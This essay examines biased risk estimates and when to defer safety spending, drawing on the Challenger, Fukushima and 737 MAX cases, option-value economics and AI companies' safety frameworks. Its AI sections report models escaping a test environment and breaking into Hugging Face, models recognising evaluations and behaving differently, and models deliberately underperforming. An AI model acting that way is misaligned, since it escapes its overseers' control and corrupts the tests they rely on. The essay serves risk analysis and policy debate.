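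Both accounts could be true. Somebody can choose a convenient number for political reasons, and colleagues who later find it in an official document can sincerely believe it. An investigator may then find that nobody still using the number is lying.

The engineers were too optimistic as well. NASA later put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, according to a press report on the space-history site collectSPACE. These figures may be a little high, since they imply only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. Even so, the engineers could have put the risk several times too low without sharing the managers' political worries.

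The low estimates may also have delayed improvements. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during its first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with the main dangers. The risk fell substantially only after disasters had made those dangers obvious.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

In 2008, a subsidiary of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risks to estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. That July, the TEPCO executive Sakae Muto asked Japan's civil engineering society to study the matter further, according to The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In March 2011, a tsunami of about 15 metres caused meltdowns at the plant.

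TEPCO could postpone acting on an alarming estimate from within its own group of companies by asking whether the estimate was good enough. It didn't have to invent a low probability. TEPCO would have paid for any protection, such as emergency power on higher ground, so the delay saved it money. That is evidence of an incentive, though an engineer with nothing at stake might also have wanted a second opinion before rebuilding part of a power station.

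Japanese courts disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In 2022, ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen. The court thought that the 2002 assessment had considerable scientific reliability and that a nuclear operator must prevent even remotely possible accidents.

Two rulings in 2025 favoured the executives. In March, the Supreme Court found Muto and another former executive not guilty in the criminal case, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. On 6 June, the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13 trillion yen award, ruling that the executives couldn't have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The court said the long-term predictions weren't "pressing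 data" that required immediate safety measures, as quoted in MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal.

Taipei Times (2025) reports that the executives had called the risks unpredictable and the studies behind the warnings not credible. Even judges who knew that the tsunami had happened couldn't agree on whether it had been foreseeable, and it must have been harder to judge in 2008. But the High Court's standard could encourage executives to request another study whenever they receive an alarming estimate, because questioning it may give them a defence in court later, while acting on it means the company has to pay for protection.

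### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the third case, the official estimate was high. A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. Five weeks later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the fleet flew for 40 years, that would average one crash every two or three years, with fewer crashes at first because most of the planes hadn't been built.

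The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the planes fly while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

If each of the 15 crashes killed 150 people, the loss would be $22.5 billion at $10 million per life, before counting the aircraft. That clearly justified fixing the fault. The FAA still had to decide whether the danger in the months before the repair justified grounding the planes, and Boeing and its airline customers would have paid most of the cost of a grounding.

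In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software before the crashes. That doesn't show that the FAA's own analysts skewed their December 2018 estimate, and 15 crashes would be a strange number to choose if they wanted to reassure people. An organization can estimate a risk frankly and still choose the cheaper action.

### How often do low estimates mislead?

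These cases are famous because disaster followed, so they can't show how often low estimates are wrong. Suppose 1,000 organizations each postpone protection against a separate danger that they put at 0.1%. If every estimate is right, there will be one disaster on average, and investigators will probably find a document in which the organization called it unlikely. If every estimate is ten times too low, there will be about ten disasters, but the document from each could look the same as if the estimates were right. Telling the difference requires counting the hundreds of deferrals after which nothing happened, which are rarely investigated.

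That count should include several decisions described earlier. CERN started its collider without the stronger safety case that Ord and colleagues wanted, and no catastrophe followed. In 2013, US regulators declined to require filters on reactor vents, and no US reactor has needed one since. In 2024, Anthropic judged that its late and incomplete tests posed minimal risk, and nobody has reported any harm from them.

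These good outcomes don't prove that the estimates were right. NASA also had 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger*, and some of its officials treated them as proof of safety.

Alarming estimates can be wrong too. Apollo lost no astronauts in space, although an analysis had given the programme less than a 5% chance of success. Jones credits much of that success to the engineers' awareness of the danger, so the forecast might have been reasonable for a less careful programme.

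### Do AI risk estimates lean low or high?

AI companies have a commercial interest in low risk estimates, because finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release, trigger expensive safeguards and attract regulators. Anthropic acknowledged this incentive when it abandoned its old thresholds. People who sell AI may also find it easier to believe that it is safe. Scott Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn about catastrophe, and neither works for a major AI company.

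Other critics suspect companies of exaggerating the risk, because AI that could destroy humanity would seem powerful enough to be worth buying, and governments might trust only a few large companies to build it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that AI already causes. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the executives believe their warnings. She also notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, which fits poorly with the theory that the warnings were meant to raise stock prices.

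Alexander makes a good case that the warnings aren't a sales tactic. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, a risk people don't usually take for a marketing campaign.

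This is evidence of sincerity, but the mortgage managers who bought second homes were apparently sincere too. Someone who was already worried about AI in 2013 may have joined or founded a safety-minded company for that reason, then spent years among people who agreed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such selection and group identity raise the forecasts. They give plausible reasons but don't measure the effect.

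Alexander also says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. His main evidence is a survey of mostly academic researchers, and he doesn't give a matching figure for company employees. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question at the same time. Asking the same people before, during and after their time at a company would be better still. An experiment could also adapt Mayraz's design by giving forecasters the same evidence about an AI system and paying some of them more if the system passes a later safety test. Nobody seems to have published any of these studies for AI risk.

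The two suspicions are partly about different estimates. A company can benefit if people believe that AI in general will become dangerously powerful, and also if they believe that its own next model is safe to release. If both pressures are real, its public statements could overstate the risk from AI in general while its internal safety assessments understate the risk from its own models. A manager setting a safety budget relies mainly on the internal assessments, and commercial pressure pushes those toward lower estimates of risk.

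### Which remedies work?

Warning people about the bias doesn't help much. When Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about it, the negotiators' guesses didn't change. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case worked far better. When the researchers asked 23 of their pairs to do this before guessing the judge's award, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The memo's author could similarly write down the best reasons to think 0.1% is too low before seeing what the programme costs.

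This is one experiment with 49 pairs of students, and some of them may have guessed what the researchers wanted. It also measured whether the two sides agreed, not whether they were right. But the exercise takes very little effort, and psychologists have reduced overconfidence and several other biases with similar instructions to consider the opposite view.

Another remedy is to separate the people who estimate the risk from those who hold the budget. Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme that already worked this way. After the programmers had checked the flight software, an independent group tested it again as a suspicious customer would. Any error this group found counted as a serious failure, and it had found only about six in the history of the software. Feynman thought the system was excellent, but he reported that managers had recently suggested cutting it back to save money.

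After *Challenger*, NASA tried to make its safety staff more independent by creating a safety office that reported directly to the agency's head. According to Jones, safety work still depended on other programmes for its funding. After *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigators concluded that the reforms had been ineffective. A new reporting line probably won't achieve much if the estimators have to ask the people they are judging for money. Estimators with their own budget could also overstate the risk if that budget grows whenever they find more danger, so it would be better to set their funding before they make an estimate.

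Outside reviewers can catch errors that insiders overlook, as the Air Force did with NASA's booster data. But their criticism helps only if someone has to act on it. Despite that review, NASA's Johnson Space Center used a booster failure probability of 1 in 100,000 in its own analysis. Anthropic already lets METR examine evidence that the public can't see. That should make a badly biased estimate harder to defend, but no controlled evidence shows how much such reviews improve estimates of rare disasters. A reviewer who hopes for repeat business may also be reluctant to disagree with the client.

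The last remedy is to record forecasts and score them later. Rewards for accuracy have had mixed results. Mayraz's larger bonuses made no difference to wishful thinking, nor did bonuses up to 200 times larger in the first three experiments by Engelmann and colleagues. In their fourth, people could take time to count coloured dots, and higher bonuses reduced wishful thinking among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Scoring may therefore help when forecasters can find better evidence, but it is unlikely to help when they can't.

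Even without a reward, a written record makes it harder to change the standard. NASA had required the shuttle engines' turbine blades to survive tests lasting twice as long as their permitted use. After cracks appeared in the blades, it replaced this rule with a limit equal to the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. If they had written down at the start that a crack meant failure, the change would have been much more obvious.

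A company can test its disaster forecast without waiting for a disaster by also forecasting near misses. Suppose the memo's author thinks that one serious near miss in 100 turns into a disaster. A 0.1% chance of disaster over five years then implies an average of about 0.1 near misses over the same period, or 0.02 a year. If these happen independently, the chance of two or more in the first year is about 1 in 5,000. Two near misses that year would be strong evidence that the 0.1% estimate was too low, provided the author had written down beforehand what counted as one.

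## When is waiting for better evidence a good reason to defer?

A company has good reason to defer safety spending if better evidence is coming, if it will arrive in time, and if the company can then do the work fast enough. In the example memo, a company that sees a 20% chance that the risk is 5% instead of 0.1% does much better by waiting a year to find out. If it sees a 50% chance, it should start at once. With AI, some warnings have come early, but safety tests are becoming less reliable, and some safeguards may take longer to build than the time left after a warning.

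### Option value

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year, when it will know more about what the valley is worth. It can still build the dam if it waits, but it can't get the valley back once it builds. Waiting can therefore be better even if the dam looks slightly worthwhile on today's evidence. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open *option value*. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for decisions of this kind in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry made a similar argument the same year.

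Business investments have the same structure. Pindyck (1990) points out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that companies usually can't recover the money they invest, but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory in a 1994 book. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) compares that book with the earlier work on conservation. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company should therefore generally want more than a positive expected return before it commits money it can't get back.

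Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. A company that waits avoids spending money it can't recover on a safety programme that may prove unnecessary, but it also risks a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models environmental policies that involve both problems. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the sunk cost of a policy often affects the best timing more than the permanence of the damage does.

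That gives some support for deferring AI safety spending, but it depends on how much of the money is sunk. Much of a safety budget goes on salaries and computing time. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its share-offering documents, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". The company could therefore move chips from safety research back to products if a danger turned out to be small. Sunk costs are a better reason to wait before passing a law, which can be hard to repeal, or before rebuilding a data centre to keep out foreign spies.

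The OECD explains that option value also requires a chance to learn. If no evidence will arrive, waiting only delays the decision. The speed of learning matters too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) says that in climate policy, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

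### The example memo with a year's wait

Suppose the company doesn't know whether its risk is 5% or 0.1%, but will find out in a year. The programme would prevent $1 billion of expected losses if the risk is 5% and $20 million if it is 0.1%. If the company waits, the programme still costs $200 million but is only 80% as effective, because it starts late.

If there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, acting now gives:

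- expected benefit: 20% × $1 billion + 80% × $20 million = $216 million
- net of the $200 million cost: $16 million

Waiting gives:

- if the risk is high: $800 million − $200 million = $600 million
- if the risk is low: the company spends nothing and gains nothing
- average: 20% × $600 million = $120 million

The company should wait, because waiting avoids an 80% chance of wasting nearly all of the $200 million. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is high, acting now is worth $310 million and waiting is worth $300 million, so the company should start now. The two choices are equally good at about 47%. Between 18% and 47%, the programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company does better by waiting.

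This assumes that the company is certain to learn the truth. Suppose instead that if the risk is high, a warning arrives only some of the time, and that the company never funds the programme without one. Waiting then loses some of its value:

| Chance that the risk is high | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, if a warning is certain | Chance of a timely warning above which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
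| 10% | −$82 million | $60 million | Any |
| 20% | $16 million | $120 million | 13% |
| 30% | $114 million | $180 million | 63% |
| 40% | $212 million | $240 million | 88% |
| 50% | $310 million | $300 million | Waiting never wins |

At 20%, even a poor warning system justifies waiting, because acting now is barely worthwhile. At 40%, the system has to be very good.

A "timely warning" in this table requires that tests detect the danger, that the company then releases the money as planned, and that it can still do the work in time. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 80% and 80%, the chance that all three succeed is only 58%. That is more than enough to justify waiting if the chance of high risk is 20%, but too little if it is 30%.

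The company also shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. If warnings arrive half the time when the risk is high, a year without one lowers the chance that the risk is high from 20% to about 11%.

### Starting small and paying to learn

The example has so far assumed that the company must commit all $200 million at once. But the memo's programme runs for five years at $40 million a year, and the company might be able to cancel it early. If the company starts now and learns after a year that the risk is low, it stops, having spent $40 million for about $4 million of benefit. If it learns that the risk is high, it continues and gains $800 million overall. With a 20% chance of high risk, this plan is worth about $131 million, slightly more than waiting.

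If the company can cancel, starting now is better than waiting whenever the chance of high risk is above about 15%. The case for deferral therefore depends heavily on whether the company can cancel. A manager who wants to wait for better evidence should first check whether the contracts allow cancellation after a year.

A company can also spend money to get the evidence sooner. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models businesses deciding whether to adopt AI, and adds a small trial to the usual choice between committing and waiting. A business that waits without running a trial can still decide later, but it learns nothing about its own organisation in the meantime.

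The same applies to safety. If the company can learn the memo's true risk only by paying for tests, waiting without them is worth nothing. A $10 million test that reliably settled the question would make waiting worth $110 million, compared with $16 million for acting now. Preparing while waiting can also add value. If hiring a few specialists in advance raised the late programme's effect from 80% to 90%, that would be worth $20 million at a 20% chance of high risk.

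Postponing a decision does not always create a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that such an option needs a limited downside, a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision about whether to use that right. A company that defers safety work without setting a date or a test has no such decision ahead of it. The downside also may not be limited if the disaster could happen during the wait.

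### Will the evidence about AI arrive in time?

Governments face the same problem with AI as the company in the memo. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the *evidence dilemma* in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks comes slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

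In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind favours releasing a technology in stages for most risks, watching for problems and then fixing them. It gives airline deregulation as an example of how removing rules can bring large economic benefits without making people less safe. But it rejects the staged approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to use theory to rule out that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because they couldn't safely find out by testing one.

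Google DeepMind defers work on some severe risks because they depend on AI abilities that aren't yet on the horizon. Researchers will know more about how to prevent these risks once they can see how those abilities are developing. The deferred risks include AI systems that rewrite their own internal parameters and some of the dangers of superintelligence. The company expects to notice these risks before they cause harm, because AI capabilities don't usually make large sudden jumps when computing power and research effort grow steadily. It also assumes that safety research will speed up along with the rest of AI research.

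Hacking partly tests this reasoning, although Google DeepMind didn't defer that risk. In April 2025, it wrote that AI models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, since they had already found at least one new software flaw. Fifteen months later, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The danger was visible well in advance, which fits Google DeepMind's reasoning. But the early warning didn't guarantee that defences would be ready, since OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models.

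Tests have also given AI companies useful evidence. In 2025, several of them added safeguards to new models because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Deferral should work this way, with a company spending more when it can no longer make a good case that the danger is low.

But Bengio and colleagues report that this evidence is becoming harder to get. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. In experiments, some have deliberately performed below their ability. Tests can also miss problems for more ordinary reasons. In one study, language models trained to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

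If tests are less likely to detect a real danger, the chance of a timely warning falls, and so does the value of waiting. A company can't fix this by testing more often if the extra tests miss the same dangers.

AI has also progressed fast enough in 2026 to make it difficult to decide how long to wait. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By August, OpenAI had paused work on Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. A company that reviews its safety budget once a year could miss most of that change, and major laws typically take several years to pass and implement.

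### Can the work be done fast enough?

A company can put some safety measures in place within weeks, such as restricting access to a model or adding a filter. Others depend on research that nobody knows how to finish, or on security that doesn't exist yet, such as the highest level in RAND's scheme.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how long the research could take. AI development takes 18 months at full speed, and the scenario allows up to 12 months of delay, so the lab has at most 30 months. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows. Getting under the limit means halving the danger nearly six times. At 2.9 months per halving, this takes more than 17 months even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety. A lab that had made no progress after 13 months would therefore already be too late.

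That rate is a guess, so the real deadline could be much earlier or later, which doesn't clearly favour waiting. A late start does little harm if safety research turns out to be easy, but if the research is slow, the company may need to begin before the evidence arrives.

### What do economic models say about timing?

The best time to act depends on where the evidence comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed evidence would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided about development. In that case, waiting is an effective way to learn. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, delaying its use also delays the evidence.

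Two recent models of AI adoption reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns about the risks. As Gans summarises them, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a technology gradually when it learns about the risks over time, while Gans (2025) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours adopting faster. Both could be right about AI, but for different risks. People may have to use a chatbot widely to discover its everyday faults, but they can't safely learn about an irreversible loss of control by letting it happen.

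These models are about when to adopt AI. Gan's are about when to do safety research, and they mostly favour doing it early, because knowledge gained now can make every later model safer. Gan calculates what a lab would gain from pausing its work on stronger models and continuing its safety research:

*value of a month's pause = (share of later danger removed by a month's research × danger still ahead) − danger from the current model during that month*

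At the start of the scenario, a month of safety research removes about 8% of the danger still to come, and the current model is not very dangerous. By month 16, the current model is much more dangerous and little later danger is left to prevent, so a pause would increase the total risk.

Safety research also reduces risk more when it is done early. The safety programme that lowers Gan's assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% concentrates the work at the beginning, starting with more than a third of the lab's computing power. Raising safety's share from 5% to about 15% for the whole period would deprive customers of the same total value of services, but would lower the chance only to 57.7%.

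The best timing in this model doesn't depend on whether the risk is high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 5%, the early programme lowers it to about 2.6%. A low estimate can mean the programme isn't worth its cost, but it isn't a reason to do the work later.

Research could be worth delaying if stronger AI models make it more productive, or if early findings don't apply to later systems. Gan tests both possibilities by asking when a lab should begin a 12-month pause and move the computing power it frees to safety:

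| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

A long wait lowers the chance of catastrophe only when both conditions hold, and then by just three percentage points. This result is fairly strong within the model, but Gan assumed safety research was productive enough that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan also placed three quarters of the danger in the second half of AI's development, which leaves time for early research to prevent most of it.

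Nobody in these models learns whether the danger is high or low. The models include what a company loses by starting late, but not what it gains by avoiding unnecessary spending. A company that thinks the risk is probably negligible could accept Gan's results and still reasonably wait for evidence.

### If-then commitments

A company that waits can decide in advance what evidence will make it spend the money. An *if-then commitment* specifies a finding and the response to it. Many of the safeguards in AI companies' safety frameworks, including those in Anthropic's original policy, work this way.

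If-then commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely should expect to give up little by making the promise, since the condition probably won't be met, while someone who thinks it is likely gets a plan for dealing with it. A commitment also makes it harder to ask for another study each time alarming evidence arrives.

The promise is weaker if its condition is vague or its response is undefined. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, a "high" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "critical" one could create unprecedented new ways. Two reasonable people could test the same model and disagree about which description fits. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had not yet defined its safety levels above the third, so employees couldn't have used it to work out what a more dangerous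 model would require.

Even a precise threshold can be based on the wrong measure. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. But developers can now make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold could be as capable as one above it.

Companies can also change a threshold as they approach it, as Anthropic did in version 3 of its policy. Such a change may be legitimate, because people who set thresholds years in advance will get some of them wrong. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that has learned something from one that doesn't want to spend the money. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

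A simple safeguard would be to let the company revise a threshold only before it runs the relevant tests. If it changed the threshold after seeing the results, the response required by the old threshold would still apply to that model. The company could then correct mistakes without escaping a commitment that the results had already triggered.

A few lines in the memo could commit the company to releasing the first $40 million within a month if outside testers can't rule out a named ability by a set date, or if the company has two serious near misses in a year. The commitment should name who decides and state that an inconclusive test counts as a failure to rule out the ability. Otherwise, the company could avoid paying by running a weak test.

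The company should also set the threshold low enough to accept some false alarms. If it can cancel the late programme after a year, a false alarm costs it about $37 million. If it misses a real warning and never funds the programme, it gives up about $600 million.
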